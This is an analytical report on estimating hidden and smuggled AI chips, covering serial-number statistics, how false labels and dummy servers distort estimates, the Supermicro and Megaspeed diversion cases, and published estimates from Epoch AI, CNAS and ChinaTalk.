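Procurement contracts give models and quantities but rarely identify individual items. For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the US non-profit research group C4ADS reviewed Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. Four A100s, for example, went to a state-owned institute for a communications platform. Restricted chips were often part of large orders for many products, which makes them easy to miss. Such a sample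 would also leave out private companies.

CNAS's estimate of smuggling comes from a simulation that extrapolates from known cases. Like other public estimates of AI chips, it does not use serial numbers. CNAS used the photographs as evidence that a market existed.

Serial numbers are best suited to estimating how many chips a manufacturer has made. Even a good sample of them would not directly give one owner's stock. If a company bought every tenth chip a factory made, its chips' serial numbers would be spread over the whole series, and the standard formula would estimate the factory's output, which is ten times the company's stock. To estimate one owner's stock, an analyst needs sales records or repeat sightings, which are covered below.

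### How disguises change the estimate

Manufacturers may number products in ways that are hard to estimate from, either for ordinary reasons, such as tracing faults to a particular week, or to mislead. The effect on an estimate is the same either way.

| Practice | Effect on the serial-number estimate | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers from a wide range | Far too high | Repeat sightings |
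| Skipped blocks of numbers | Too high | Gaps between serials, and final digits |
| Separate series treated as one | Too low | Different items with the same number |
| Swapped or false labels | Too high, too low or unchanged | Printed against digital identifiers |
| Dummy units | Total often unchanged, but stock at the site too high | Switching units on |

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 boards but skips a block of serial numbers, numbering them from 1 to 5,000 and from 50,001 to 55,000. An analyst with a random sample of 100 serial numbers would estimate a total of about 55,000. The mistake is easy to spot because the skipped block is about 80 times the average gap between sampled numbers. In a sample of 100 from an unbroken series, the longest gap is usually about five times the average, and fewer than one sample in 100 would contain a gap more than ten times the average.

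Small skipped blocks leave less obvious gaps, but if they begin or end at round numbers, the final-digit test that worked for German tanks can detect them. Neither test will find unused numbers scattered at random through the series. A factory that used only half its numbers this way would appear to have made twice as many items as it had, and the analyst would need other evidence, such as a count of components, to find the error.

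Pooling separately numbered series makes the estimate too low, as in the earlier example of four factories that each numbered their items from 1 to 2,600. An analyst could detect the mistake by finding two different items with the same number, but small samples seldom contain such a pair. In that example, 12 sightings have only about a 2% chance of including one, while 300 sightings would include about 13. The analyst also needs a second identifier, such as a UUID, to tell two items with the same number from one item seen twice.

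This matters for AI chips because the Jetson format starts a new series for each manufacturer every week. An analyst who kept only the last six digits would pool a hundred series a year from two manufacturers, and the resulting estimate would be close to the output of the busiest week.

**Swapped labels.** Swapping labels among sampled items doesn't change the estimate, because the set of numbers stays the same. Copying a label from an older item usually makes the estimate too low, but the effect can be small. In the example of 12 serial numbers with a highest value of 9,600, suppose that the next highest is 8,900. If a false label replaces the top number with one below 8,900, the estimate falls from 10,400 to about 9,600.

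A false number at the top of the range distorts the estimate much more. If the label reads 96,000 instead of 9,600, the estimate rises to 104,000. The other 11 serial numbers would then look very odd, because it is practically impossible for that many random numbers from such a long series all to be 8,900 or less.

The most direct check is to compare the printed serial number with the one the chip's software reports. According to Nvidia's manual, these match, so a difference suggests that somebody has changed the label or replaced the board. But the owner controls the computer that sends the reported number to the inspector, and could falsify it. A signed certificate is stronger evidence because forging one would require the device's secret key.

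An analyst can also compare estimates from different parts of a server. If chassis numbers imply 1,250 servers with eight chips each, there should be about 10,000 chips, plus spares. If board serial numbers imply 40,000, at least one of the two series is misleading. The comparison works only if the identifiers are independent. The barcode on a Jetson module contains its serial number, a network address and a part number, but agreement among the three proves little because they are all on one label. Comparing a board's serial number with codes that another company put on its memory would be more informative.

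### Dummy servers and moved labels in the Supermicro case

The alleged Supermicro scheme, one of the largest known smuggling cases, involved both false labels and dummy units. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against three people linked to an unnamed US server maker, widely believed to be Supermicro (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). They allegedly sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the end user.

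Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, when the real servers had already gone to China. Some of these dummies were in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and for a later Commerce Department inspection, which Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, defendant Ting-Wei Sun and a broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto dummies and their boxes while surveillance cameras recorded them.

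Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Another defendant, Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

The Justice Department's announcement does not specify where the stickers came from. If they had the real servers' numbers, an inspector who compared the labels with the sales records would have found nothing missing. An estimate of the manufacturer's total output from those labels would also have been correct, but the regional counts would have been too high for Southeast Asia and too low for China. If the stickers had invented numbers, the total could have been wrong as well, but the manufacturer could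 have found the false numbers by checking its records.

Photographs in court papers can also mislead. In this case, the Justice Department published pictures of the staged dummy servers, and an analyst who collected serial numbers from those pictures without reading the text would treat replicas as evidence of real servers.

Inspectors can expose dummies by switching on a random sample of units. If a share d of the units are dummies, the chance that n tests all miss them is

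(1 − d)ⁿ

If half the units are dummies, five tests have a 97% chance of finding at least one dummy. If only a tenth are dummies, a 95% chance requires 29 tests. The number of tests hardly depends on how many servers are in the warehouse, so even a site with thousands would need only a few dozen. Testing stored servers is difficult in practice because they are in boxes and not connected to power. The inspectors, not the owner, must also choose which units to test.

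### Random identifiers and repeat sightings

The serial-number formula doesn't work when numbers are assigned at random, because the highest number no longer indicates how many items came before it. But each item still has its own number, so an analyst can tell when the same item turns up twice. The fewer items there are, the more often repeats occur.

If there are N items and every sighting is equally likely to be of any of them, two sightings have a 1/N chance of being the same item. With n sightings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. If r of the pairs match, then

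N ≈ n(n − 1)/(2r)

Suppose an analyst has 300 random sightings, which form 300 × 299/2, or 44,850, pairs. If both sightings are of the same item in three of those pairs, the estimate is 44,850/3, or about 15,000 items. This is a form of capture-recapture in which one set of sightings serves as both lists.

The estimate is much less precise than one from sequential numbers. Chance could easily have produced one repeat or seven instead of three, so the 90% interval runs from about 5,800 to 55,000. With sequential numbers, the same 300 sightings would have given the total with a standard error of about 50. But more sightings quickly improve the precision, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sightings. With 600 sightings, the analyst could expect about 12 repeats, which would halve the percentage error.

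Finding no repeats also suggests a minimum for the total. If there were 15,000 items, 300 random sightings would include at least one repeat about 95% of the time, so an analyst who found none could be fairly confident that there were more than 15,000.

Unused serial numbers do not affect this method because it counts items rather than numbers, so an analyst can use it to check a serial-number estimate. If the serial-number formula gives 30,000 and repeat sightings give 15,000, with enough repeats to rule out chance, about half the numbers are probably unused. The method can also estimate one owner's stock if all the sightings come from that owner's hardware.

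The estimate is sensitive to uneven sampling, though. Suppose that a tenth of the 15,000 chips account for 90% of the sightings because their owners keep advertising them. The 300 sightings would then contain about 24 repeated pairs instead of three, and the estimate would be only about 1,850 chips. It would also miss chips that never leave a guarded building. Analysts must decide what counts as a separate sighting, because two photographs from the same advertisement are not independent.

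False labels make the estimate too low when several items carry copies of one label, because they look like repeat sightings of a single item. They make it too high when an item gets a new label between two sightings, because the repeat is hidden. If the dummies in the Supermicro case received new numbers between the August audit and the later inspection, anyone relying on the labels would have counted each dummy twice.

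### The manufacturer's registry

A manufacturer that numbers its chips randomly can still keep a registry, a list linking each identifier to a production date and a buyer. It can count the entries to find its total output. An investigator who is given the registry can look up the 300 random identifiers to learn when the factory made each chip and who first bought it. The registry therefore provides more information than sequential numbers would, and the investigator doesn't need to estimate output.

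A registry also exposes many false labels, because the manufacturer can recognise a number that it never issued, one that belongs to a different model, or one that appears in two places at once.

Nvidia already offers a limited service of this kind for Jetson modules. Some modules it made between October 2024 and May 2025 contain a faulty component, and the forum notice *Jetson Orin NX Series Modules* directs customers to a web page where they can enter a serial number to check whether their module is affected. The company must therefore have records that link each module's serial number to how it built that module, at least for this product.

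A sales registry cannot show where a chip went after the first sale. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer's records would have listed the company in Southeast Asia as the buyer, just as the defendants allegedly intended. CNAS has proposed that exporters notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, is re-exported or changes owner. This would keep the records up to date for honest owners, but inspectors would still need to check that the chips were at their recorded locations.

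## Subtracting traced chips from chips produced

Analysts who can't see hidden chips can still try to limit how many there could be. They estimate how many AI chips manufacturers have made, subtract the chips they can trace to an owner or a place, and treat the residual as the most that anyone could be hiding:

residual = chips produced − chips traced

The weak points of estimates based on smuggling cases are the sample of hidden chips and the detection rate. This method avoids both, but it requires two very large totals, chips produced and chips traced, which chip makers rarely publish.

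### From revenue to chips

Nvidia seldom discloses how many AI chips it has sold, so Epoch AI works the number out from the company's accounts in four steps.

1. **Revenue.** Nvidia reports revenue from data-centre computing hardware every quarter. It came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. Epoch AI deducts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services.
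2. **Product mix.** Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation of chips that followed Hopper (the H100 and H200).
3. **Price.** Press and analyst reports suggest an average of $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper chip in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip.
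4. **Units.** Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips. At those prices, $11 billion would buy between 262,000 and 333,000 B200s.

Price is the hardest input to estimate. Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, and in one cost breakdown, the price of an eight-chip H100 server is 38% higher than the price of its chips alone. Epoch AI accounts for this by widening its price ranges rather than modeling it separately.

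In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals for both generations, excluding China, which allowed Epoch AI to check its model. His total of 6 million Blackwell GPUs was a count of dies, and each Blackwell chip has two.

| Shipped through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
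| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The 2% difference understates the model's error in computing power. A Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so undercounting Blackwells matters more than overcounting Hoppers. The model's total is about 10.7 million H100e, 7% below the 11.5 million implied by Nvidia's figures.

The Hopper result is also not fully independent of Huang's figures, so the Blackwell result is the fairer test. Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI's allocation gives Hopper revenue of about $126 billion. Partly because of Huang's disclosure, Epoch AI raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025, which brought its chip count closer to his.

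For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI has to estimate both revenue and price. Google buys them from the chip designer Broadcom, which reports its total revenue from AI semiconductors and has told investors that custom processors make up about 65% to 70% of it. Epoch AI subtracts what other customers spent, then estimates the price from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's median price for the newest model, the TPUv7, is $12,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

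In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images of two large sites and guesses about what share of all Trainium2s those sites held. The next month, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.1 million chips too high, equivalent to about 730,000 H100e, and Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure.

### Limits set by packaging and memory

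The scarcest component limits how many AI chips can be made, as it did with German flying bombs, so component supplies can cap an estimate of production without any sales data. A typical AI chip combines one or more dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips require, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the memory.

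Suppose each chip needs two dies and eight memory stacks, and a company has a million dies, 3.2 million stacks and enough packaging capacity for 600,000 chips. It has enough dies for 500,000 chips but enough memory for only 400,000, so it can make at most 400,000 chips.

Packaging data gave a better early figure for Trainium2 than evidence from data centres did. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Epoch AI now estimates from Amazon's disclosure that about 1.1 million were delivered in 2025.

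Component limits are most useful for estimating Huawei's output, because Epoch AI has no revenue figures for Huawei's Ascend chips and relies on other analysts. For 2024, most estimates of Ascend 910B output were between 400,000 and 450,000, though the Financial Times reported only 200,000. Estimates for 2025 vary more, especially in the split between the 910B and the more powerful 910C. The table includes figures from the research firm Bernstein and the US Commerce Department. The last column converts each pair of chip counts to H100e at the rates Epoch AI's totals imply, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

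| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascend chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | – |
| Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | – |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis's total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's in chips but about 40% higher in computing power. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis's work because it is more detailed, and gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's figures fall outside that interval, so it looks too narrow unless SemiAnalysis is much more reliable than Bernstein.

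SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained roughly 2.9 million dies from TSMC through intermediaries. A 910C uses two dies, so they would be enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, or about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 together imply 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would have used 1.9 million dies. Huawei could therefore have made all of these chips without any dies from SMIC. This may explain the Commerce Department's low figure, which Epoch AI suggests may include only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

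That leaves a million TSMC dies, enough for another 500,000 910Cs. Huawei may have lost some in packaging, used some before 2024 or kept some in storage. Huawei also gets dies from SMIC, so its total output isn't limited to what it can make from the 2.9 million TSMC dies. Memory limits the total regardless of who makes the dies. SemiAnalysis's article on the CloudMatrix 384 estimates that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million memory stacks before the US restricted their export. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Huawei could make more with any memory it gets from Chinese suppliers or smugglers.

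### Assigning chips to owners

To get the traced part of the total, Epoch AI allocates the chips sold to their likely owners. Nvidia's largest customers are Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies, usually about half, but doesn't name the companies. Epoch AI uses estimates by Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia to split that revenue by company. For 2024, this puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at 21%, Meta's at 11%, and Amazon's and Google's at 8% each.

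Epoch AI had no comparable analyst estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the shares until they fitted Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. For instance, it raised Meta's share to about 13%, because a constant 11% would have meant that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget.

Large buyers also get more chips for their money. If they account for a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is

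(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

Buyers that make up half the market and get a discount of 5% to 10% receive 3% to 6% more chips than their spending would buy at the average price.

Small errors in these shares can change the residual by many chips. Epoch AI estimates Oracle's share of Nvidia's AI chips in the first three quarters of 2025 at 7% to 8%, or just over 500,000 H100e. Each percentage point is therefore about 70,000 H100e, and an error of five points in the big buyers' combined share would change the residual by about 350,000 H100e.

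Epoch AI has better evidence for CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave's filings show that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. In 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, so Epoch AI divided the added power by the estimated power needed for each newer chip. Including chips awaiting installation, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in rent that year. CoreWeave's revenue was $5.1 billion.

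For xAI, Epoch AI uses the capacity of the company's two big data centres in Memphis, about 550,000 H100e. It assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon, all TPUs made through 2025 to Google and all Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group.

This subtraction doesn't track individual chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia never attributed a sale to one of its biggest customers when the chips went to China. If that assumption is wrong, the traced total includes some hidden chips, and the residual isn't an upper limit on their number.

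### The residual at the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper cites Epoch AI's data for a world total of 20.2 million "chips", of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. The unit is almost certainly H100e, because Epoch AI gives cumulative sales of about 20 million H100e, more than half of them in 2025. The traced figure also fits this unit. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest owners had 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would be 14.3 million H100e, and adding xAI and CoreWeave brings the sum to 15.7 million.

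That leaves about 4.5 million H100e untraced at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners. At the 2025 rate of sales, manufacturers would have sold at least another 10 million H100e during 2026.

Most of the residual is probably not hidden. Epoch AI lists its owners as neoclouds (such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda), government-backed projects outside the United States, companies that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. Tesla has reported 120,000 H100e. The residual should also include smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e.

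The total also leaves out AI chips from several smaller designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel. Epoch AI thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's computing power. If they made up the full 10%, they would add 2.2 million H100e, which is 1.5 times the residual. The total excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory too, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, because the model counts chips sold rather than chips made.

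### Why the residual is fragile

A residual is the difference between two large numbers, so a small percentage error in either becomes a large one in the result. Suppose that the standard error is 1.0 million H100e for the total and 0.8 million for the traced part, about 5% in each case. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the residual is

√(1.0² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.3 million

That is 28% of the 4.5 million residual, and the 90% interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.6 million H100e.

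The errors may not be independent, however, as Epoch AI warns when comparing its estimates for different owners. If it has assumed too high a price for Nvidia's chips, both the total and the traced part will be too low, and the errors will partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors, the standard error of the residual would fall to 0.6 million. Errors in the owners' shares do not cancel this way, because they change the traced part but not the total.

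Simple mistakes can matter as much as uncertain prices. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had not subtracted them from the "other" category. This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The traced part was correct, so the whole error fell on the residual and equalled about 30% of the 3.36 million H100e now listed under other owners. An uncertainty interval simulated from prices and market shares would not have accounted for this kind of mistake.

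Tracing more owners reduces the residual but not its error. Koopmanschap and Barten think that analysts could probably trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips", which they use as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They don't show how they get from 4.5 million to 1 million. Even if analysts traced another 3.5 million H100e without any error, the estimate of one million remaining would still have a standard error of 1.3 million, so the true figure could be zero or 3 million.

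### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

The same subtraction works for a single company, where the analyst can sometimes use counts instead of market shares. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff had catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The gap is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

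The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation. More than half of the imported GPUs were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres they visited.

The gap between the two records does not show that 50,000 GPUs went to China, since some of the hardware may have been in storage. A letter released by Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Even large companies with nothing to hide may have chips waiting for electricity, as TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports of Amazon.

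Timing could explain another part of the gap. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips arrived in November 2025, the last month of the import data. If Nvidia's staff did their count before then, those chips would account for about a third of the gap. A difference in units is a less likely cause. Counting Blackwell dies as GPUs would double the import figure, but the GB300s cost about $45,000 each, a normal price for a whole chip.

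It isn't certain what Nvidia counted. Stanciuc describes the figure that was 50,000 short as Nvidia's count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, not an inventory of what its staff had found. If so, Nvidia might not have known about some of its partners' sales, and the gap would be weak evidence of where the chips are now.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls. Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and had also inspected warehouses. It maintained that none of the hardware had gone to China, but would not say whether the amount in the warehouses matched the gap. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators. According to Stanciuc, two of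 them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this.

Nvidia's account of its sales is also hard to reconcile with the customs records. The company says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and US authorities give the same date, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia says it has since sent only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. Those shipments would not account for $787 million of new GB300s, though a server maker or distributor might have supplied them from existing stock. US officials checked Megaspeed in person in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), but that was five months before the GB300s arrived.

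Epoch AI includes all 50,000 GPUs in its table of alleged diversion, but its simulation allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

### Comparison with nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have used the same kind of subtraction for decades. For each accounting period, a plant adds the material it received to its opening stock, then subtracts what it shipped and what it still has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the difference "material unaccounted for".

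In a plant that processes plutonium as a liquid or powder, this difference is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has stolen anything, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. By 1994, the difference at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, had reached about 70 kilograms, most of it residue inside the plant's equipment. Inspectors therefore compare the difference with its standard error and investigate when it is too large to be a measurement error.

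This works poorly when the plant is large. The IAEA's standard for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, is a measurement uncertainty of 1%. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of catching a theft, the theft must be at least 3.3 times the standard error, or about 260 kilograms. Inspectors therefore take stock more than once a year and use seals and cameras.

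For AI chips, the same calculation has a standard error of 1.3 million H100e. A hidden stock would therefore have to reach about 4.2 million H100e before analysts could detect it with that reliability, even if they had traced every legitimate owner.

Chips can be counted individually, like the sealed fuel assemblies that the IAEA treats differently from powder. The number of assemblies should balance exactly, and a single missing one requires an explanation. The world total for AI chips has a large error because analysts infer it from revenue and prices rather than counting chips. In Megaspeed's case, investigators could use the serial numbers and sales records described earlier to find out which of the 136,000 imported GPUs were missing.

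## Estimating smuggled chips from court cases, leaks and resale listings

Analysts have studied the chips smuggled into China more closely than any other hidden stock. They have no registry or complete customs record, so they extrapolate from known smuggling schemes. The table gives the three main public estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
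| ChinaTalk, 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

All three count only chips that physically entered China. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk estimates 53% for the two together and 16% for smuggled chips alone. Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled share is higher, at roughly a third, because its total for China leaves out rented chips.

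### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS (2023) gave even odds that smugglers would get more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. It warned that its inputs were partly subjective and that the result mainly showed that large-scale smuggling was plausible. CNAS's 2025 estimate for 2024 was 11 times as high.

The later estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes into China. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers and send on part of the hardware. CNAS based inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders on press reports where it could.

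CNAS also counted 132 marketplace listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one forum, Baidu Tieba, stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Applying these averages to all the listings gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips, close to the 100,000 that CNAS reports for December 2024. This assumes that sellers who gave no figure held as much on average as those who did, that no two sellers were advertising the same chips, and that the chips existed. The total is also the stock at one date, which can be much smaller than annual sales, since a seller who holds 400 cards and sells out every month sells 4,800 a year.

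CNAS calls the stock figures "patchy and likely unreliable", but it is less careful about its total for 2024. It writes in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, and in another that more than 100,000 is more likely than not. Because the estimated range starts near 20,000, it supports only the second, weaker statement.

ChinaTalk took the CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from its own simulation. It counted each chip in the CNAS estimate as one H100e because it assumed smugglers would want the best hardware. But the CNAS mix includes many A100s, each equal to about a third of an H100e, and Epoch AI converts the same estimate to only 103,000 H100e.

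ChinaTalk then added the two medians, the two low ends and the two high ends. The resulting range is too wide if the errors for the two years are independent, as it was for China's total. The median is too low, because each year has a small chance of a very large figure and the sum has two such chances. Epoch AI's own simulation of the two-year total, in numbers of chips, shows the size of both effects. The medians of 136,000 and 216,000 add up to 352,000, but the simulated total has a median of 378,000. Its range is 191,000 to 1.01 million, compared with 140,000 to 1.16 million from adding the low ends and the high ends.

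### Alleged diversion

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, from evidence of diversion and from evidence of resale. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain, and somebody in China then has to buy it, so the two estimates should be similar.

The diversion estimate starts from the 12 alleged cases used in the overlap test, which total about 282,000 H100e, including 141,000 for Supermicro and 111,000 for Megaspeed.

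Prosecutors valued the Supermicro servers at $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. That estimate looks reasonable because Megaspeed's imports, more than half of them Blackwells, averaged about $34,000 per GPU, and $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 GPUs at that price.

The number of servers that reached China is much less clear. The indictment explicitly alleges that only $510 million worth went there, in April and May 2025, which is about 29,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rate. But it also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Epoch AI therefore simulates a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is investigative reporting rather than an indictment, it uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips.

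Two further adjustments apply to all the cases:

total = alleged amount × share of allegations that are true / detection rate

Epoch AI's median estimate of the share that is true is 80%, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Its median estimate of the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has come to light, is 25%, with an interval of 10% to 80%. The table applies these values to the full 282,000 H100e.

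| Share of allegations true | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.7 million | 690,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 2.3 million | 900,000 | 280,000 |
| 94% | 2.7 million | 1.1 million | 330,000 |

Uncertainty about the allegations changes the estimated total by a factor of about 1.5, while uncertainty about the detection rate changes it by a factor of eight, so courts could settle every charge without narrowing the estimate much.

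Epoch AI's median for this route is 530,000 H100e, well below the 900,000 in the middle of the table. Discounts on the two largest cases explain most of the difference. At the midpoints of their ranges, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed about 55,000. Adding the ten smaller cases gives a total of about 190,000 instead of the alleged 282,000, and the formula then gives about 610,000. Discounts on the smaller cases, or a Megaspeed distribution weighted towards zero, could explain the remaining gap.

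The estimate also depends heavily on when somebody makes it. Just before the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, the same calculation would have given about 270,000 H100e instead of 610,000. Dividing by a detection rate is supposed to allow for cases that nobody has found yet, so one discovery should not more than double the result. If 610,000 is right, the true detection rate before the indictment was about 11%, not 25%. ChinaTalk's median also rose after the indictment, but only by 30%.

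### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI gives two different ranges for its detection rate. The main text gives 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, and a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's figures are consistent with each other, since a lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples) with those endpoints has a median of 24.5%. If the upper endpoint were 80%, the median would be 28%. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate. At 80% accuracy, a detection rate of 80% gives about 280,000 H100e, while a rate of 60% gives about 380,000.

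A larger problem is that Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals, even if officers never intercepted a shipment.

The true rate may be lower. Tax authorities can demand records from everyone they tax, whereas BIS, according to CNAS, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and both Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what it can investigate inside China. Detection also takes time, and investigators had longer to find chips diverted in early 2024 than chips diverted in late 2025, when the volume was greater. Using a single rate for both years therefore probably corrects too little for 2025.

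Size has the opposite effect. If the tax and fraud figures are shares of cases, they are too low for the model, which uses the share of computing power. That share is usually higher, as in the invented example of 1,000 shipments.

Customs seizures don't help much in choosing between these arguments. Malaysian officers stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, worth about $9.5 billion at Megaspeed's average price, so the two seizures equal roughly 0.25% of a year's flow by value. That figure covers only interceptions in one country, and authorities may still trace shipments that got through.

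### Vendors and their sales

The resale estimate, which borrows much of its design from CNAS, multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells:

total = vendors × chips per vendor / share of smuggled chips that vendors handle

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors in 2024 | 38 to 150 | CNAS's range |
| Vendors in 2025 | 20 to 200 | Wider, because fewer reports counted vendors |
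| Chips per vendor per year | 204 to 12,000 (95% interval) | CNAS's range |
| Chips per vendor per year during the H20 ban | 1% chance of more than 40,000 | Financial Times report on one large reseller |
| Share that vendors handle | 57% to 96%, median 82% | Middlemen in all the known diversion cases |

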